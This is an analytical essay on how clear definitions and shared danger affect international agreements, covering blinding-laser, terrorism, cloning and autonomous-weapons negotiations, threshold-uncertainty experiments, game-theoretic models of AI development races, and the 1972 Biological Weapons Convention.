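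Doswald-Beck credits two products with convincing ministries in 1995 that blinding laser weapons were no longer a distant prospect. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. The United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol outright at the last preparatory meeting in January, but it reversed its position on September 1 after a campaign by activists and members of Congress. States adopted the protocol on October 13.

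The negotiators argued over almost every element of the definition. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on a named type of weapon. The protocol therefore covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, a phrase from the new American policy. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second function. The American delegation said the phrase covered weapons for which blinding was one of several functions, and the ICRC persuaded the others to write that reading into the text.

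Defining blindness was harder. Some delegations wanted a figure so that the parties could establish a violation, but the only figures available came from the study of eye disease. On the Snellen scale, a person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. A specialist on laser injuries told delegates that the scale was irrelevant to a weapon that destroys part of the retina, because it measures blur. He recommended describing the disability instead. The protocol includes both such a description and the 20/200 figure, and the parties declared that they would revisit the definition if necessary.

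The protocol is weaker on detection. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use, but four objected that this would require verification, and the negotiators settled for a ban on use and transfer. On responsibility, Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, so the duty to take precautions falls on the state rather than the individual soldier.

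Doswald-Beck calls the protocol on blinding laser weapons the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) more cautiously calls it the first in more than a century to precede a weapon's wide deployment. The protocol is good evidence that a precise medical account can support a ban before there are victims. But the armed forces gave up very little. They kept laser range-finders, target designators and even lasers for use against optical equipment, although a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars.

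### Terrorism

Governments have tried to write a general definition of terrorism since 1937, when the League of Nations adopted a convention that never entered into force. *Defining Terrorism in International Law* also describes a 1972 American draft that covered unlawful killing, serious injury and kidnapping with an international element. The draft exempted certain acts by or against members of a state's armed forces, which foreshadowed later difficulties.

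The current attempt at a comprehensive anti-terrorism treaty began with a draft that India first proposed in 1996 and that negotiators at the United Nations took up in 2000. The draft makes it an offence to intentionally cause death, serious injury or major damage when the purpose is "to intimidate a population, or to compel a Government" or an international organisation to do something. This describes the act about as clearly as most criminal law does. By early 2002, states had agreed on the wording of most of the 27 articles. UN News' *Exemptions hold up drafting of UN comprehensive anti-terrorism treaty* reported that Richard Rowe, the Australian diplomat who coordinated the text, said everything else would fall into place if states could settle article 18, on exemptions.

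The dispute was over a few words in article 18. One version exempted the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, on the ground that the laws of war already govern them. The Organization of the Islamic Conference wanted to exempt "the parties" to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation. Under the first version, a militant who attacks an occupying army may be a terrorist while the soldiers are not, whereas under the second the laws of war would govern both. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee* records Iraq's delegate asking for an unequivocal distinction between terrorism and the struggle of peoples for self-determination. Every delegate could work out what each wording would mean in Palestine and Kashmir.

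Meanwhile, governments agreed on narrower treaties. Dawn's *Deadlocked anti-terror pact* (2001) counted 12 existing UN conventions on subjects such as hijacking, hostage-taking, bombings and terrorist funding. A government can agree to prosecute people who seize airliners without deciding which armed movements are legitimate, and any government with an airline has an interest in doing so.

Naming the act is only part of the explanation, though, because the bombings convention has its own exemption for armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2001) acknowledged that the specific conventions contained provisions similar to the ones it criticised in the general draft. States apparently tolerated provisions in a treaty on one kind of attack that they would not accept in a treaty defining terrorism itself. Even so, when Pakistan joined the bombings convention in 2002, it declared that the convention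 did not apply to armed struggles for self-determination against foreign occupation, and several governments formally objected.

The deadlock has continued. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* summarises a debate in late 2025 in which delegations condemned terrorism unequivocally and some insisted on distinguishing it from struggles against occupation. A number of them thought it was too early for a negotiating conference because delegations still disagreed on key concepts. The working group on the convention met twice that session. In October 2026 India was still calling for the convention's adoption, according to The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026).

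More careful drafting would probably not have helped, because the governments understand each other's texts and reject them for their content. A vaguer treaty might have attracted more signatures, but its parties would have kept applying it to different people.

### Human cloning

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Hardly any government defended the practice, and the technique was well understood because it had been used to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. Scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and prompt the egg to develop into an embryo. To produce a child, a doctor must then transfer the embryo to a womb. In research cloning, scientists instead extract stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which ends its development.

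A treaty could ban transferring a cloned human embryo to a womb, or ban making one at all. Belgium, supported by Britain, China, Japan and others, proposed banning reproductive cloning and letting each country decide about research. Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries wanted to ban both. They objected mainly on moral grounds, that scientists should not create human embryos in order to destroy them. They also argued that once laboratories could lawfully hold cloned embryos, a transfer to a womb would be hard to detect. Supporters of the narrower ban could answer that national law can license the research and punish the transfer, as British law already did.

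In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. Neither side could get wide support for a treaty, so a year later they agreed to work on a declaration with no legal force. The Assembly adopted it on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. A reader can take this to condemn all human cloning, or only the forms that are incompatible with those principles. Britain voted against the declaration and said that its stem cell research would continue.

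The states all opposed reproductive cloning, but they failed to ban it because many would not accept a treaty that banned nothing else. They feared that such a treaty would make cloning for research look legitimate. The states could describe the harm they agreed on clearly enough for a treaty, but they disagreed about whether cloning for research was also harmful.

The Council of Europe had already reached a binding agreement on cloning with a less precise text. Its 1998 protocol prohibits any attempt to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being", but leaves national law to decide what counts as a human being. A country that permits research on embryos and one that forbids it can therefore both join. The binding agreement was possible only because it left open the question that later divided the United Nations.

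### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and for much of that time they could not agree on what the term meant. American policy uses it for any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes some naval defence guns that have shot at incoming missiles on their own for decades. A 2018 Chinese paper limited the term to systems with several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn beyond their makers' expectations. The choice of definition therefore determined how severe a ban would be, because the Chinese one would forbid almost nothing that any army wants and the American one would cover so much that a ban would need a long list of exceptions.

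A functional definition like the American one has since become the usual starting point, but it can be hard to observe whether a weapon meets it. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may look the same from outside. A News notes that public information does not always show how far a human took part in a particular attack. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the person who switches on the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

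Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding one by the end of the year. The conference, which ended early on November 21, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

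About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", a looser term than "binding rules", which may account for some of the extra support.

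The governments came closer to agreeing on what autonomous weapons are but still disagreed on whether to bind themselves. This is evidence that a clear account of a harm is not enough to produce an agreement. The blinding laser protocol came out of the same convention, where decisions were also expected to be made by consensus, but in 1995 its main opponent decided that it could do without the weapon. Armies are now building autonomous functions into more of their weapons, and the states with the most to give up are among those refusing to be bound.

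### Evasion and outdated lines

Another drawback of precise lines is that people can see what they can get away with. India and Russia advertised a range of 290 kilometres for their BrahMos cruise missile, just under the missile regime's 300-kilometre threshold. Russia belonged to the regime at the time, but India did not. After India joined in 2016, the two countries tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres.

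Lines drawn in an agreement also go out of date. The 1868 declaration on exploding bullets covers only projectiles under 400 grams, because its drafters wanted to protect individual soldiers but still allow artillery shells. Within about fifty years, air forces were firing small explosive rounds at each other's aircraft, and governments came to accept them despite the limit. Proposals to cap the computation used to train AI face the same difficulty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that better algorithms will make models trained at any fixed cap more capable over time.

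The case of Novichok supports defining bans by purpose. Soviet chemists developed this family of nerve agents in secret, and the agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention still prohibited the attack because it forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The parties added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, which brought them under the rules on declaration and inspection.

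Periodic review is the other remedy, but it works only if the parties can agree on changes. The states that adopted the laser protocol spoke of revisiting the definition of blindness and the question of banning production, but they have never amended the protocol. At the 2026 conference, procedural disputes prevented any review of how states were implementing the CCW.

The Montreal Protocol has a better mechanism. Two-thirds of its parties can vote to tighten the limits on gases it already covers, and the new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. This keeps the limits current, but governments must agree in advance to be bound by changes they may oppose. They accepted that for refrigerants and spray cans, but would probably be far less willing to accept it for weapons.

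## Whether a shared and clear danger changes the incentive to cooperate

If a shared understanding and a clear account of a harm make agreement easier, they must do it by changing what each government gains from restraint. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Beyond some line everyone loses, including whoever crosses it.
2. Everyone knows where the line is.
3. The loss outweighs what a state could gain by crossing first.
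4. Each state knows that the others believe this too.

If all four are true, the states are in a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement then mainly has to reassure each state that the others won't race, though they may still race if each expects the others to.

A shared understanding of the danger is supposed to establish that everyone loses and that everyone knows it, and a clear account is supposed to show where the line is. Neither shows how much a party would gain by crossing that line first. The third premise, about the size of that gain, therefore needs separate support, and most of the disagreement about AI concerns this premise.

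### From gradual harm to a danger threshold

Economists have formalized this argument for climate change. In a model by Scott Barrett of Columbia University, countries can cut emissions cheaply up to a point, after which further cuts are expensive. If the damage from emissions rises gradually, countries face a prisoner's dilemma, but a known danger threshold can turn it into a coordination game.

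Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the model in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* with groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each chip represented a cut in emissions and paid €0.05 to every member of the group, including the buyer. A cheap chip therefore earned the group €0.50 in total, but its buyer paid €0.10 and got back only €0.05. All ten students would gain if everyone bought cheap chips, but each would gain even more by buying none.

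The experimenters then added a threshold for other groups, in which everyone would lose €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. If nine players have bought fifteen chips each, the tenth can complete the total for €6 and save €15, so buying is now the selfish choice. But the tenth player cannot reach 150 alone, and so should buy nothing if the other nine buy nothing.

Groups without a threshold bought 49 chips on average, while groups with a known threshold bought 151, and eight out of ten of the latter avoided the loss. The threshold also made promises more reliable. Each player announced a non-binding pledge before buying, and 33 percent bought as many chips as they had pledged when there was no threshold, compared with 98 percent when there was one. A known threshold gave players a selfish reason to keep their pledges.

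### How precisely the line must be known

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that cooperation in a game survived when players were unsure how much they would lose by crossing a dangerous threshold, but collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. In the model, a player who might lose €10 or €20 with equal probability has the same reason to cooperate as one who would certainly lose €15. Uncertainty about the threshold's location does more damage to cooperation because it weakens the effect of each player's contribution.

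Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They used the same chips and €15 loss, with 500 students in groups of ten. In some groups the threshold was exactly 150, and in others a computerised wheel picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had chosen.

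The last expensive chip a group needs to reach the top of the range costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 the buyer gets back. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 145 and 155, that chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range runs from 140 to 160, the chip lowers the chance by only one twentieth, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The chip would still be well worth buying for the group, since all ten players share the benefit.

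In general, full cooperation is stable only if *X* ≥ (*c* − *b*)(*Q*max − *Q*min), where *X* is each player's loss, *c* is the price of an expensive chip, *b* is the amount the chip pays back to its buyer, and *Q*max − *Q*min is the width of the range. With these payoffs, the widest range that allows stable full cooperation is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The theory therefore predicts an abrupt change in behaviour between a range of 10 and a range of 20, and the students behaved much as predicted.

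| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the last chip | Groups avoiding catastrophe, out of 10 | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 for certain, and 6 with a chance of 30% or more | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0, though one group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

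The results for the known threshold and for the widest range are identical in the two 2014 papers. They probably come from the same groups, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

Groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds bought 77 chips on average, compared with 49 when there was no threshold. Vague fear of a catastrophe raised their spending by more than half, but they still fell well short of what they needed to be safe.

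However, the formula also implies that the range of possible thresholds over which full cooperation is stable grows in proportion to the loss, which advocates of agreements on extreme risks could use in their favor. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would in theory have been stable even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. For a harm as bad as human extinction, governments might not need to know the threshold very precisely, provided that each government's own restraint noticeably changes the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier work by McBride that reaches a similar conclusion, that more uncertainty can raise contributions when the thing at stake is valuable enough.

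### Unknown probabilities and early warnings

Unlike the players in the poker-chip games, policymakers who worry about a new technology usually don't know the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues studied how people act in that situation. They put 300 Magdeburg students into groups of six and gave each €40. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of the money they had kept.

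When the threshold was known to be €120, all ten groups reached it. In two other versions, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, in steps of €20, and the students knew the probabilities. Only two of the ten groups in each version collected at least €120. The last two versions also hid the probabilities. In one, each student chose a colour, unknowingly altering the odds, and one group reached €120. In the other, the odds depended on how a student in a separate room arranged 50 balls on a sheet without knowing what they were for, and no group reached €120.

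These counts exaggerate the failure somewhat. When all thresholds were equally likely, the best total for a group was €100, which gave it a 46 percent chance of success, so a group that stopped there had acted sensibly. The uncertain versions were still coordination games, because the possible thresholds were far enough apart for a player's contribution to matter. But they were harder, with a stable outcome at every step from €0 to €120 instead of two clearly distinct ones.

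Players who lacked a clear target based their contributions on what the others gave. In the version with the 50 balls, the group that began with €6 in the first round collected €26 over all ten rounds, while a group that began with €14 collected €118. Governments that face an uncertain danger may likewise judge an agreement by what the others do in its first year or two.

Better science could narrow the uncertainty before it is too late. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether that would restore cooperation, using a similar game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or to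 $108–$132.

Average contributions were $119 with a known threshold and $101 with the full range. The wide warning raised them only slightly, to $109. The narrow warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. This fits the earlier finding that the range must be quite small, and information that arrives late must also overcome the group's existing habits.

Groups that received no warning contributed $101, close to the best total for the group of about $107. Purely selfish players should have contributed about $11. These groups still faced a better than even chance of disaster because the threshold might be very high. In this game, uncertainty about the threshold was a bigger obstacle than selfishness.

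### From students to states

The experiments are good evidence about how thresholds affect incentives, but weaker evidence about diplomacy. The students had equal means, played anonymously and could lose only a few euros. States differ greatly in power and wealth, deal with each other for decades, and can punish those who don't cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to enforce cooperation, as a model for cases where fear of the threshold is too weak a deterrent.

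Officials may also bargain differently from students. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014), 102 experienced policymakers and business leaders played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. This group rejected low offers more often than undergraduates did. If this carries over to treaties, governments may turn down an agreement that benefits them because it benefits a rival more.

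Two features of the laboratory make cooperation easier than it is in the world. First, the experimenters gave all the players written instructions, so each player knew how the loss worked and could assume that the others did too. Governments have no equally authoritative source, and scientific panels fill that role only in part. Second, a player who held back saved a few euros, but no player could gain an advantage over the others by crossing the threshold first. The experiments therefore provide much evidence about the effect of a known threshold, but almost none about whether the loss would outweigh a prize for crossing it first.

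### A worked game with a prize for racing

In an invented example that includes a prize for winning, two states must each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that wins the race gets 10 and a state that loses it gets −8, but if there is a catastrophe, each gets −100. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

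Their best choice depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If one racer creates a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The table gives the other expected payoffs, calculated the same way. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 whatever the risk.

| Risk with one racer / with two | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Race while the rival races |
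|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 8.9 | −8.92 | −1.02 |
| 7% / 10% | 2.3 | −14.44 | −9.1 |
| 10% / 20% | −1 | −17.2 | −19.2 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent when one state races and 2 percent when both do, racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −1.02, when they would each have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both agree that the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good. At 7 and 10 percent, the states are in a coordination game, where each does best by copying its rival. At 10 and 20 percent, holding back gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the states hardly need an agreement.

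The loss from the catastrophe is 100 in every row. Governments could agree on how bad it would be and still be in different games because they disagree on how likely it is. AI experts disagree more about this likelihood than about any other estimate.

Now suppose the two states disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The confident state puts it at 1 percent if one state races and 2 percent if both do, while the worried state puts it at 7 and 10 percent. The confident state will race whatever the other does. The worried state knows this and races too, because its expected payoff is −9.1 if it races and −14.44 if it holds back, even though it believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when both race. A government's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it considers the danger small.

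Two states may fail to cooperate even if they hold identical beliefs about the danger. In the coordination game, a state that holds back while its rival races does very badly, while a state that races against a restrained rival does only slightly worse than under joint restraint. A state that believes in the 7 and 10 percent risks should therefore hold back only if it is at least 88 percent sure that its rival will too. This is why the premise of mutual knowledge matters. Privately believing that the rival is probably worried too would not make a state sure enough, but a treaty, a joint statement or reliable verification might.

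The payoff from losing the race matters just as much. Many advocates of racing describe losing as an end to national independence, so suppose that it also has a payoff of −100. A state that holds back while its rival races then gets −100 for certain. If it races too, it gets −56 when the risk with two racers is 20 percent, and −94.5 when the risk is 90 percent. Racing is therefore the better response to a rival that races, at any risk below 100 percent.

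Joint restraint is still possible when states see a rival's victory as being as bad as extinction. With risks of 10 and 20 percent, a state whose rival holds back still prefers holding back, with a payoff of 3, to racing, with a payoff of −1. But no state would hold back if its rival raced, and each would need to be about 92 percent sure that the other would hold back. Officials who tell the public that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they also sincerely warn of extinction.

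### When the rival will go ahead anyway

Recent models of AI races reach conclusions that seem to contradict each other. The most pessimistic conclusion comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the mental work that humans can. The first state to deploy wins the prize, but if its system is unsafe, both states are ruined.

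Suppose, again only for illustration, that the prize is worth *V*, the chance of a safe outcome is 80 percent, ruin would do 500 in damage to each state, and deployment costs 10. The state that deploys expects 0.8*V* − 100 − 10. The state that waits while its rival deploys expects −100, because it shares the risk of ruin but has no chance at the prize. The expected damage of 100 is the same in both cases, so each state prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 137.5.

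Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where states deploy at an expected loss to themselves. If the damage doubles to 1,000, the upper figure rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. In this model, a greater danger therefore deters no state and widens the region.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. In the worked game, suppose the risk is 50 percent whether one state races or both do. If the rival races, racing yields −49.5 and holding back yields −54, so the danger does not change the choice, as Tan finds. But if the rival holds back, racing yields −45 and holding back yields 3. The suicide region exists because Tan's model leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys.

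Tan defends the omission by arguing that the two models cover different moments. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled states that choose before a race begins, and found that cooperation is stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. These assumptions may fit the last weeks before a deployment, but they are less convincing for a race that takes years, because each side then has time to watch the other and change course.

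The model also implies that an accident short of catastrophe, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals, would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the rewards. This seems too strong even under the model's own assumptions. An accident would change nothing if it only convinced states that ruin would be worse than they had thought. But if it convinced them that a safe outcome was only 40 percent likely, the prize needed to trigger deployment would double from 12.5 to 25, because the winner would be less likely to collect it.

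A further result is that two governments could agree about a danger and race harder because of it, if each believes the other is more likely to cause the harm. Suppose each state thinks it is the more careful developer, with an 80 percent chance of safety against 70 percent for its rival. Each then gains 50 in expected safety by deploying first, which exceeds the cost of 10. Both should race even if the prize is worthless, and the greater the danger they see, the stronger their reason to race.

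### When a state can choose to pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state can race or pause. A racing state accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it wins, while a pausing state develops slowly and safely. The outcome depends on the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win, and on which state is ahead. The authors sort the possibilities into four worlds:

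- *Safe Harmony*: the danger is so great that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- *Trust*: each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a coordination game.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- *Preemption*: both race.

By their formulas, for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the boundary between Preemption and Trust falls where the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of winning. Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9 times. Anyone who thinks losing control means extinction will easily put the harm above both thresholds, which is why the authors are hopeful about a moratorium.

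The hope for cooperation depends on assuming that a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. In the model, the harm from defeat can never exceed the full value of winning, while the harm from losing control has no upper limit. The model therefore doesn't fit a government that regards defeat as equivalent to destruction. The "pause" is also milder than it sounds, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the technology safely. The model is less informative about a permanent ban, under which neither state would get the technology.

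States that share a view of the danger can still behave differently, as they do in the Subversion world. Both states consider losing control equally bad, but only the leader pauses. It has a good chance of winning safely and little reason to gamble, whereas the state behind can win only by taking risks.

### When danger depends on the pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

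In a model of two competing firms, a safety threshold for capability rises at a steady rate as research advances. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and generally becomes more likely the further the firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing at exactly the rate the threshold rises.

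The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two quantities. The first is the extra growth both firms would enjoy by racing together. If the risk is smaller than this, they race, and pacing cannot last. The second is what a single firm would lose by slowing down while its rival raced on. If the risk is greater than this loss, racing by both firms is no longer stable. Between these two cut-offs, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a coordination game, and the outcome depends on the firms' confidence in each other. This range is large in one of the paper's numerical examples, where the cut-offs are risks of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

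Below the lower cut-off, the firms do not regret racing because both prefer the extra profit to the extra safety. But they count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted the public's losses would have more reason to pace than the firms in the model do.

The result relies on several favourable assumptions. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which the climate experiments suggest is a demanding condition. Danger also falls when the leader pauses and research catches up, whereas in Tan's model a state gains no safety by waiting. Finally, the firms can see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time, a firm that cheated could build a lead before its rival responded. Pacing then survived at moderate risk only if the delay was short enough, but at high risk it survived any delay because cheating was not worth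 the danger.

### Information about rivals

In some models, openness between rivals can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in an early model that teams which know more about each other's progress may take greater risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states that trade safety for speed while unsure of each other's abilities. Learning those abilities can raise or lower the risk. A state that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful, but two states that discover they are level have the strongest reason to neglect safety. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that this temptation peaks when states are nearly level.

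The disagreement comes largely from whether players can respond to what they learn. If each side chooses its level of safety only once, knowing that the rival is close just raises the pressure. If each side can respond to the other over time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress lets it respond to cheating, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. States in a long competition are closer to the second situation. Tan suggests that monitoring calms both sides while neither can deploy, but that the first situation may return near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

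### Uncertainty about who will gain

Although uncertainty has mostly harmed cooperation so far, the political scientist Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that one kind helps. Governments, he wrote, reach agreement more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Governments that cannot tell how rules will affect them in the future have less reason to fight for rules that favour their present position, and more reason to choose rules they could accept in any position.

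The worked game supports him. At risks of 1 and 2 percent, both states race. If their chances of winning are even, each expects −1.02 from the race and would prefer to sign a reliable agreement worth 3. But if one state knows that it would win nine times out of ten, it expects about 6 from the race and would refuse the same agreement even if verification were perfect. The danger is the same in both cases, but the second state knows that its likely gain makes the risk worth taking.

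Uncertainty about who will win a race matters less for cooperation as the danger grows. In a race between two competitors, once the risk of disaster passes about 5 percent, even the favourite does better with restraint. This uncertainty therefore helps most with harms that governments consider real but unlikely, as many appear to consider loss of control over AI.

Roussel and colleagues find something similar. Doubling the technological uncertainty in their model lowers the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable for two equal states from about 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of winning. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model it makes a lead or a burst of speed less decisive, so it is close to Young's uncertainty about who will win.

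Young's argument doesn't conflict with the threshold experiments. The experiments concern uncertainty about where the danger begins, which makes cooperation harder, while Young's argument concerns uncertainty about who would come out ahead, which makes it easier. The best time for an agreement would therefore be when governments understand the danger well but can't yet tell which of them would benefit most.

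Information about the danger often also reveals who is ahead. A test that shows which AI systems are dangerous, for example, may also show whose systems are the most advanced. Even when the race is still open, governments may feel sure of the outcome. If each is convinced that it would win nine times out of ten, each will expect a payoff of 6 from racing and refuse to cooperate, although at least one of them must be wrong.

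## Biological weapons: agreement on the harm without a way to check

A government that gains little from a weapon can give it up without checking whether its rivals do the same. By 1969 the United States was close to that position on biological weapons, which helps explain how states could agree in 1972 on a treaty with no inspectors.

### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the 1960s the army was producing them at a plant in Arkansas. In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department collection of documents from the period, Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare,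 because it lumped together two separate programmes. Separating them made it possible to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence, such as immunisation, without waiting for a treaty or asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The army kept its nerve gas, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

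Officials had military reasons to think the United States would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Infected soldiers can fight on for days before they fall ill, wind and sunlight make the effects of an attack hard to predict, and a contagious disease can spread back to the attacker. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks. But in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the military found that aircraft could spread living agents across very large areas. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009) describes how scientific advisers used this potential to argue for renunciation, because the weapons were cheap and American research risked showing poorer countries how to kill on a nuclear scale.

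Disgust probably also played a smaller part. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed the use of both chemical and biological weapons, and the death of thousands of sheep near a nerve gas test site in Utah in 1968 had embarrassed the army. But when Nixon spoke of weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", he was discussing chemical weapons and the protocol. His stated reason for giving up biological weapons was their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". If disgust had been his main motive, he would probably have given up nerve gas as well. Disgust better explains why no government was willing to defend biological weapons in public, which made it easier to propose a treaty and awkward for governments to refuse it.

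### The treaty and its obligations

Britain, which had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s, proposed in 1968 that biological weapons be negotiated separately from chemical ones, and it presented a draft convention the following year. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both until March 1971. The British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union left that provision out of the text they agreed.

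The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons. Tucker and Mahan report that Nixon ridiculed the convention in private. The convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The US Senate approved it only in December 1974, together with the Geneva Protocol, after a long dispute over whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

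The main obligations are these:

- Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them.
- Article II gives them nine months to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful use.
- Article III forbids passing them to anyone or helping anyone make them.
- Article IV requires each party to enforce the ban on its own territory.
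- Articles V and VI tell parties to consult each other about problems, and allow a party that suspects a breach to complain to the UN Security Council.
- Article VII promises help to a party that the Security Council finds a violation has endangered.
- Article X commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it.

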